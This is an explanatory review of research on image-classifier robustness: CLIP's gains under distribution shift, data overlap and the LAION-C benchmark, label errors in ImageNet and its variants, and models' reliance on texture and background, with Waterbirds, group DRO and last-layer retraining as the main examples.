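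$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

This loss is low when each image is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and each text is closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the text vectors of the class names and picks the class with the most similar one. Suppose the dot products with "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25. With τ at 100, the highest value Radford and colleagues allowed, the logits are 30, 27 and 25, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of 94.7%. A user can change the list of classes by typing different names.

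### Above the line

The table compares CLIP with an EfficientNet-L2 that was trained on ImageNet's labels and a large collection of extra images. The linear probe, unlike the zero-shot test, uses ImageNet's training labels.

| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
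| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points less accurate than EfficientNet-L2 on ordinary photographs but 14 points more accurate on renditions. On ImageNet-V2, it scored 70.1%, which was lower than EfficientNet-L2's score but above the line through the scores of AlexNet and the best model of 2019. That line gives about 64% for an ImageNet model with CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places zero-shot CLIP well above the baseline on average over the five shifted sets in the table.

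The linear probe raised CLIP's ordinary accuracy by 9.2 points but lowered its accuracy on most of the shifted sets. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose to 75.9%, almost exactly what the line gives for a model with 85.4% ordinary accuracy. Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled pictures per class, and found that effective robustness shrank as that number grew.

One explanation is that a zero-shot model has no opportunity to learn cues that are useful only on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues point out that it can still learn spurious features that its web pictures share with the test pictures. They also repeatedly checked CLIP's scores on full validation sets while tuning it, so its development wasn't entirely independent of the tests.

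Some of CLIP's advantage comes from being able to choose class names. One set of video frames has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks. Earlier researchers scored ImageNet models on that class by pooling their predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, but CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Choosing names to suit each test set raised average effective robustness by five points, mostly through large gains on a few sets. On ObjectNet the gain was 2.3 points.

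### Captions or training pictures

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in both its training images and its use of text. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to its training data. Some of the paper's experiments train the same kind of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with text, using either the captions, as in CLIP, or class labels.

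| Training | Share of ImageNet-Captions | Ordinary accuracy | Average over five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5% | 9.9% |
| Class labels | 30% | 29.3% | 9.2% |
| Class labels | 40% | 33.8% | 11.2% |
| Class labels | 100% | 48.7% | 18.4% |

Interpolating between the second and third rows suggests that a label-trained network with 31.5% ordinary accuracy would have a shifted average of about 10.2%. The caption-trained network scored 9.9%, so learning from text gave it no extra robustness. This is good evidence that captions alone don't produce CLIP's advantage. However, both networks were weak, and the comparison can't rule out that captions help when there are hundreds of millions of them.

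Radford and colleagues trained one CLIP model on about 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection, and another on an equal number of captioned images from their own web collection. Average zero-shot accuracy over their test suite was nearly the same, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the model trained on YFCC100M scored much higher on flower species (48.6% compared with 21.7%) and lower on car models (3.8% compared with 10.9%). Radford and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how many relevant pictures each collection contained, since photographers often take pictures of flowers and birds, for example.

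### Copies and look-alikes

The simplest form of exposure would be copies of the test pictures in the training set. Radford and colleagues trained a separate network to detect near-duplicates and ran it on 35 test sets. The median share of test pictures with a near-duplicate was 2.2%. If a share r of the pictures has copies, the copies change overall accuracy by

$$r\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{copied}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{other}})$$

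If r, the share of copied pictures, is 2.2% and the model gets 70% of the other pictures right, copying can raise its accuracy by at most 0.66 points, even if it gets every copied picture right. The largest gain that Radford and colleagues measured was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Their detector may have missed some copies among 400 million pictures, but copying could explain CLIP's lead on renditions only if the detector had missed a great many. ObjectNet's pictures are newer than CLIP's training set, so the training set can't include any of them.

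Look-alikes are harder to rule out than exact copies, because a web collection may contain thousands of strawberry cartoons without containing any from ImageNet-R. Radford and colleagues think that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflects the amount of creative content in its training set. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023, 2024) as evidence that test sets defined by artistic style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. These styles are therefore not unfamiliar to models trained on such collections, but overlap alone doesn't show how much of a model's accuracy depends on it.

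*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks, and attributes its robustness to natural shifts at least partly to data overlap. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, provide a small test of this idea, because Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training set. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 92.5% for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and instead relies on a training set so varied that nearly everything is familiar.

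However, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features scored 99.2% on the digits, so the image network had captured the differences between them. The weak point was matching those features to the digits' names.

A model that has seen many cartoons and then recognises a new one has generalised to a new picture, but not to a new style. Exposure to the style probably explains much of CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It is a less plausible explanation for ObjectNet, where zero-shot CLIP beat EfficientNet-L2 by almost four points despite much lower ordinary accuracy. However, the web also has many photographs of untidy rooms, so exposure may have helped there too.

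### Why ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C was designed for models that had learned from mostly clean photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. They then built LAION-C, a test set of distortions meant to be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
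|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slightly bent line segments |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
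| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells in a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern |

Each of the six distortions has five levels. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of its classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. They removed pictures that showed objects from more than one broad class. With 273 pictures per broad class, the set has 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 images.

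Besides the search, two kinds of evidence suggest that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on web images. LAION-C is farther from LAION, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (computed here with a CLIP image network) of about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also do worse on LAION-C, and their accuracy varies more. Among nine models pretrained on two billion LAION pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common robustness sets.

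Low accuracy on a distortion is weak evidence that the distortion is unfamiliar to a model, because it can be hard for other reasons. Stickers, for example, cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues also set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance. The search found corrupted pictures in LAION but doesn't show how common they are. Together, these results make it very likely that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar to web-scale models, but they don't show how much that familiarity raises the models' scores.

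To check that LAION-C was solvable, Li and colleagues took a large model pretrained on LAION and trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures altered with the benchmark's six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. Training on distortions can therefore add about 30 points without making a model better at ordinary recognition, and a high ImageNet-C score could come partly from the same kind of training.

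### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of them. They also tested 19 students in a dark laboratory booth. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for blocks with high accuracy. Every student completed ten blocks of 60 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each saw only two of the distortions, so about six students saw each distortion.

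| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 52.6% | 68.2% | 49.8% | 55.4% | 22.4% | 98.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
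| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% | 47.0% |

EVA-G and EVA-02 are large vision transformers, pretrained on tens of millions of pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their averages exceed the best person's by about 12 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from shapes, stickers and the checkerboard, where EVA-G averaged 77% and the best person 47%. On the other three distortions, EVA-02 averaged 63% and the best person 64%. A person's score on one distortion is based on 300 pictures and has a margin of error of up to six points, so the differences on these three distortions are too small to rank people and models.

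Li and colleagues describe the result as models overtaking people, who had been far ahead in comparable experiments a few years earlier. ResNet-50's scores still show that gap. The researchers find the progress reassuring because the best models' training data probably didn't include these distortions.

That is plausible for the checkerboard, but less clear for shapes and stickers. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the models do well on covered objects. At the highest levels, when little of the object is visible, some models still give the right answer, probably by using the remaining background. A person has less reason to guess "boat" from a few specks of blue, and has only a few seconds to answer.

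The models and people also failed on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two observers are each right 60% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Agreement on 70% of the pictures would then give κ = 0.375. Between people and models, κ was at most about 0.45, in the same range as for older models. The newer models have become more accurate on distorted pictures without becoming much more similar to people in their errors.

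### Wrong and missing labels

Once models get nine in ten test pictures right, errors in the labels start to matter. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Seven trained annotators first studied the pictures in each class and revised the class definition where the pictures didn't fit the name. They then drew boxes around the objects a viewer notices at once, helped by suggestions from several models. A second round of checking was still under way when the paper appeared.

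| Listed classes in the picture | Original label valid | Original label not valid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 pictures, or about 12% of the set. Of the pictures, 33.3% show objects from several classes and 3.8% show none. The share of wrong labels is far higher than in the organisers' own check, partly because Volkov and colleagues identified objects more strictly. They traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake.

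The share of images found to have several valid labels depends on the labelling rules. Four earlier re-annotations found shares between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original aim of labelling every visible object, which they dropped because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. The annotators were also not wildlife experts, and ImageNet has many animal classes.

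Under the new labels, an answer counts as right if it matches any valid label, and pictures without one are left out.

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% |

The models that rely least on ImageNet's training labels gained most. EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including the mistakes. According to the published figures, EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 pictures. Given its accuracy on pictures whose original label is valid, at most 42,570 of the matches can be on those pictures. EVA-02 therefore repeated the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 pictures where the annotators had rejected it. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a minimum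 of zero.

### How many ImageNet-A labels are wrong?

Test sets derived from ImageNet reuse its classes and often its labelling methods. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in these sets without relabelling the images. They took the images for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 predicted the same class and counted how often that class differed from the official label.

On ImageNet-A, the two models agreed on 3,541 of 7,500 pictures, and 14.80% of these shared answers contradicted the label. Some shared answers are simply shared mistakes. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, 2.57% of the shared answers were wrong by the new labels. Volkov and colleagues subtract that rate:

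$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

They estimate that at least 433 pictures, or 5.8% of the set, are mislabelled. The same method gives 436 of 10,000 for ImageNet-V2, 456 of 30,000 for ImageNet-R, 2,861 of 50,889 for ImageNet-Sketch and 436 of 18,574 for ObjectNet.

The bound holds only if two models agree on a wrong answer no more often on hard pictures than on ordinary ones. That is doubtful for a set selected for its difficulty. Suppose two models make independent errors and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer half the time. If each has accuracy a, the share of wrong answers among those they agree on is

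$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2}{a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2}$$

| Accuracy of each model | Wrong share of agreed answers | Resulting estimate of mislabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.0% | 417 |
| 70% | 8.4% | 226 |
| 60% | 18.2% | 0 |

The proportion of mistakes that two models share rises steeply as accuracy falls, even though their errors remain independent. The pair also agreed on just 47% of ImageNet-A, compared with 68% of ImageNet-V2 and 75% of ImageNet-R, which suggests that at least one of them was much less accurate on ImageNet-A. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of models like GPT-4o are only weakly correlated with those of other vision models. But that result comes from ordinary ImageNet pictures, so it may not hold for hard ones.

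The two error rates are also calculated differently. On ordinary ImageNet, the models could match any valid label, but each ImageNet-A picture has only one label. If both models name another object that is in the picture, the method counts the label as wrong even though it is only incomplete. The researchers who cropped ImageNet-A had already discarded some pictures for this reason.

Other errors push the estimate down, since the method can't find wrong labels on the 3,959 pictures where the models disagreed. So 433 is better read as a rough estimate than as a lower bound. PEcore G's 92.6% on ImageNet-A leaves about 555 errors. If several hundred labels are wrong or incomplete, many of those errors may be correct answers, and a difference of one or two points between leading models would be weak evidence that one is more robust.

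### Multimodal language models as classifiers

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o accept images but answer in words, so researchers have to decide how to match each answer to an ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues compared the usual methods. In a closed-world test, the prompt lists all 1,000 classes. In an open-world test, the model describes the main object freely, and a text network finds the closest class name. A multiple-choice test offers a few options, one of them correct.

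GPT-4o's accuracy on the same 625 pictures, with the original labels, depended heavily on this choice.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four options, with three random wrong ones | 99.6% |
| Four options, with wrong ones that EVA-02 often confuses with the label | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes in the prompt | 74.7% |

Smaller decisions about how to run the test also affect the scores. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gave answers outside the list for 27% of the pictures in the closed-world test. Kisel and colleagues mapped each of these answers to the nearest listed class, which raised the model's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. On a smaller sample, its accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when it received ten pictures per request instead of one. GPT-4o handled batches of ten well, but its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten pictures came from the same class, because it tended to give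 them all the same label.

Kisel and colleagues also relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 classes, leaving out most wildlife except dogs. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy in its best test rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 90%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. (Kisel and colleagues count any answer as right when a picture contains none of the listed classes, which is the case for 4.3% of the pictures, so their scores are slightly generous.)

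GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o both scored 77.6% in open-world tests, GPT-5.4 on all 1,000 classes and GPT-4o on 625. The two sets seem about equally hard, since Qwen3-VL scored 76.7% on the smaller one and 77.0% on the larger. On this rough comparison, GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4o at naming ImageNet objects freely, though the labels and scoring rules differed somewhat. Scores for models released since then will be comparable only if the test method is the same.

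The new labels also allow a small robustness test within ImageNet, because Volkov and colleagues marked which pictures show toys, drawings or other depictions. On 410 such pictures with a single valid label, accuracy was lower than on all single-label pictures by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, 4.2 for EVA-02 and 9.8 for EfficientNetV2. EVA-02 still recognised more of the depictions than GPT-5.4 (87.3% compared with 75.6%).

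## Reliance on backgrounds, textures and other spurious features

A classifier may lose accuracy on sketches or photos taken in untidy rooms because it relies on texture or background, but these test sets change several things at once, so the drop alone can't show which cue is responsible. To isolate a cue, researchers can make pictures in which two cues indicate different classes and record which cue the predictions match. They can also compare accuracy on pictures that keep the usual link between a class and a spurious feature, such as cows and grass, with accuracy on pictures that break it.

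### Why training rewards any predictive cue

Standard training lowers a network's average loss on the training images, and any cue that correlates with the label helps to lower it. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works on the training images but fails elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of networks that learned to recognise pneumonia partly from hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-rays.

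A shortcut can be the best strategy for the training data. Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, a blurry outline indicates the right type 90% of the time, the background does so 95% of the time, and the two cues err independently. Their log-odds then add up. For a landbird's outline in front of water, the log-odds of "landbird" are

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.20 - 2.94 \approx -0.75$$

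which is a probability of 32%. "Waterbird" is therefore the right answer for most such pictures in training. If birds later appear on both backgrounds equally often, the correct probability of "landbird" for the same picture is 90%.

A correlation between a cue and a class in the data doesn't prove that a network uses the cue. Choi and Lim found that only 15% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are underwater, since most are on beaches, but a network could still recognise the turtles by their shells. Three claims about a network's use of a cue each need their own evidence.

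| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The cue is present in the network's features | A simple classifier can read the cue from those features |
| The cue changes predictions | Answers change when researchers alter the cue and leave the object alone |
| The cue explains failures on a benchmark | The failures largely disappear once the network stops relying on the cue |

### Texture against shape

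*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested people and networks on silhouettes and outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but outlines differ from photographs in more than texture. The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues, using style transfer to give one object the texture of another. One shows a cat with elephant skin, which a ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant".

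The four tested networks classified all the source pictures correctly, so each network could recognise both the plain object and the plain texture. People saw each conflicting picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told them there was no right answer. The table gives the share of shape-based answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

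| Observer | Shape-based answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

This is strong evidence that texture changes these networks' predictions more than people's. However, the share excludes answers that matched neither cue, and both people and networks gave many of those. It also measures a preference, so a network with a share of 22% may represent shapes well but give more weight to texture.

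*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) compares people and networks on 120,000 pictures of 3D models with substituted textures, shown from many viewpoints. People again relied heavily on shape, while networks tended to rely on texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also changed the preference by training on ImageNet pictures that were each repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the repainted version. When a ResNet-50 was trained on the repainted pictures, 81% of its answers were based on shape, compared with 22% after ordinary training.

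Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias in convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. The rise to 81% without a change of architecture is evidence against the strong form of that view. However, choosing the class that matches an outline doesn't prove that a network combines the parts of the outline as people do.

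A preference for texture may not explain why networks fail on corrupted pictures and renditions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared shape preference with accuracy for several versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape-based answers | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
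| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The network with by far the strongest preference for shape did slightly worse on corrupted pictures than the ordinary network. The network in the last row preferred texture as much as the ordinary one but was more accurate on all three test sets. Training on repainted pictures can therefore improve accuracy without changing the final preference, and the shape share alone doesn't explain the scores on either shifted set.

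### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how backgrounds affect classification by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into a set of nine broad classes, including dog, bird, vehicle and fish, called ImageNet-9. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on about 45,000 unaltered pictures and the other on about four times as many. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

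| Test pictures | 45,000 training pictures | Four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 42.2% | 55.8% |
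| Box around the object blacked out | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Box filled with copies of the background | 40.5% | 43.6% |

For the network with more training pictures, accuracy is 20.7 points lower on pictures with random backgrounds than on unaltered pictures. Part of that drop comes from rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting. A pasted background from the object's own class has the same traces but no misleading information, and it lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. To exclude the effect of these traces, Xiao and colleagues compare own-class with random-class backgrounds and find a gap of 14.3 points.

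Results on black backgrounds are harder to interpret because, although these backgrounds contain no misleading scenery, they are unlike anything in the training photographs. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, so readers can check whether a result depends on the colour black.

The background-only scores are far above chance, but a little of that accuracy comes from the object. The missing box still reveals the object's size, and a network trained only on objects on black backgrounds scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

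Backgrounds helped much more often than they hurt in unaltered photographs. For about 35% of the test pictures, the network trained on 45,000 pictures was right on the full picture but wrong when the object appeared on a random background. The background misled it on about 3%. When the researchers searched for the most harmful background, they found one that caused a misclassification for 87.5% of the objects, but backgrounds this harmful are rare in ordinary photographs.

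Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller background gaps, between 6 and 14 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more pictures of the same classes explained the difference. Finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more pictures barely changed it. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but their gaps tended to be smaller, so they used both backgrounds and objects more effectively.

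With the smaller dataset, training on images with random backgrounds raised the network's accuracy on such images from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 86.0% to 73.2%. Some of that loss comes from ignoring useful information. People also use context, especially when an object is blurry, so a system that will always see familiar scenes may do better if it uses the background.

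### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to study what happens when a correlation of known strength breaks. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. A classifier must label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In training, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

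Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each of four groups. A classifier that looked only at the background would correctly classify the 4,555 images with matching backgrounds, out of 4,795 in total. Its accuracy would be 95% overall but 0% in two of the four groups.

Real networks also use the bird. One ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the group where it did worst (its worst-group accuracy). The last column contains invented accuracies that reproduce both figures.

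| Group | Training pictures | Share | Example accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |

Even 0% accuracy on waterbirds on land would lower the average by only 1.2 points, because there are so few of them. If half the birds of each type were on each background, the average in this example would be 86.9% instead of 97.3%, even with the network's accuracy in each group unchanged.

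The Waterbirds test set divides each type of bird equally between backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they report average accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues also use this weighting, while Roder and Schweighofer don't. Both papers report a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for standard training, but the average is 98.1% with the weighting and 93.6% without it. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are comparable between papers only if they use the same weighting.

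### Minimising the worst group's loss

Standard training minimises the average loss, which the largest group dominates. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one picture. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, so their pictures have more influence on the next update to the network.

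This formula isn't enough for a large network, which can fit every training picture. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, leaving almost nothing to minimise, even if the network has only memorised the 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the training pictures, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data.

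| Training on Waterbirds | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The same limits that helped group DRO made standard training perform far worse on the smallest groups. A network that can't fit every picture will get some wrong, and standard training concentrates those errors where they raise the average loss least.

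Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test pictures. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Combined with the strong penalty, such an adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

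Drawing training images equally often from every group is simpler than group DRO and gives much of the same benefit. In a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with equal sampling, and 91.4% with group DRO.

Both methods require a group label for every training picture, so someone has to know the spurious feature in advance. The labels needn't be perfect. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% under standard training.

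### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in forests might not have learned the features that identify waterbirds, or it might have learned them but give the forest too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by testing networks on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
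|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds correctly classified about 94% of birds in its worse class when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits were roughly the sum of contributions from the bird and the background. Suppose a landbird gives the "landbird" logit a lead of 3 over the "waterbird" logit, and a water background reduces that lead by 4. The network would then misclassify the landbird on water but classify it correctly on a grey background.

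In that case, changing the weights should be enough. Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps all of a trained network except its last layer and fits a new one on a small set of held-out images in which every group is equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

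The networks in these experiments had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds. To check that this wasn't the only reason for their results, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit, the spurious feature, above a second, more complex image. When the digit matched the class in every training picture, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the class from the lower image when that image showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It was less successful when the lower image showed a car or a truck, unless the digit didn't match the class in at least a few training pictures.

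The evidence from Waterbirds supports three claims: the network's features encode the background, the background changes its predictions, and correcting the weight given to the background removes most of the failures in the worst group. The grey-background test also shows that a network can learn good features for the birds and still do badly on the benchmark.

### When few pictures break the correlation

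Most of these corrections need pictures in which the spurious link fails. Roder and Schweighofer tested what happens without such pictures by training once on all of Waterbirds and once on only the groups in which bird and background match. Their method trains a small detector on 287 pictures with hand-marked birds, then automatically pastes the remaining birds onto other backgrounds.

| Method | Worst group, all training pictures | Worst group, matching pictures only |
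|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Automatic background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining fails in the second setting because it has no balanced pictures to learn new weights from, even though the features are probably still good. Background swapping creates the missing pictures, but works only when the spurious feature lies outside the object. Group DRO also did worse here than in the original study, even with all the training pictures. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by average accuracy, without using group labels.

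*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five correction methods when data is very scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. Delzer and Bender kept the correlation in the validation set too, since a hospital with few unusual cases for training won't have many for tuning either. They found that choosing a model or its settings became unreliable with so few examples from the small groups. Automatic tools for assigning group labels also struggled with complex features and very small groups.

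Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which slightly alters pictures to change the network's answer and uses them to correct the training set. However, Bender helped develop that method, and the study applied group DRO to an already biased network instead of training with it from the start. The ranking is therefore tentative until there is another comparison, but these caveats don't affect the warning about tuning.

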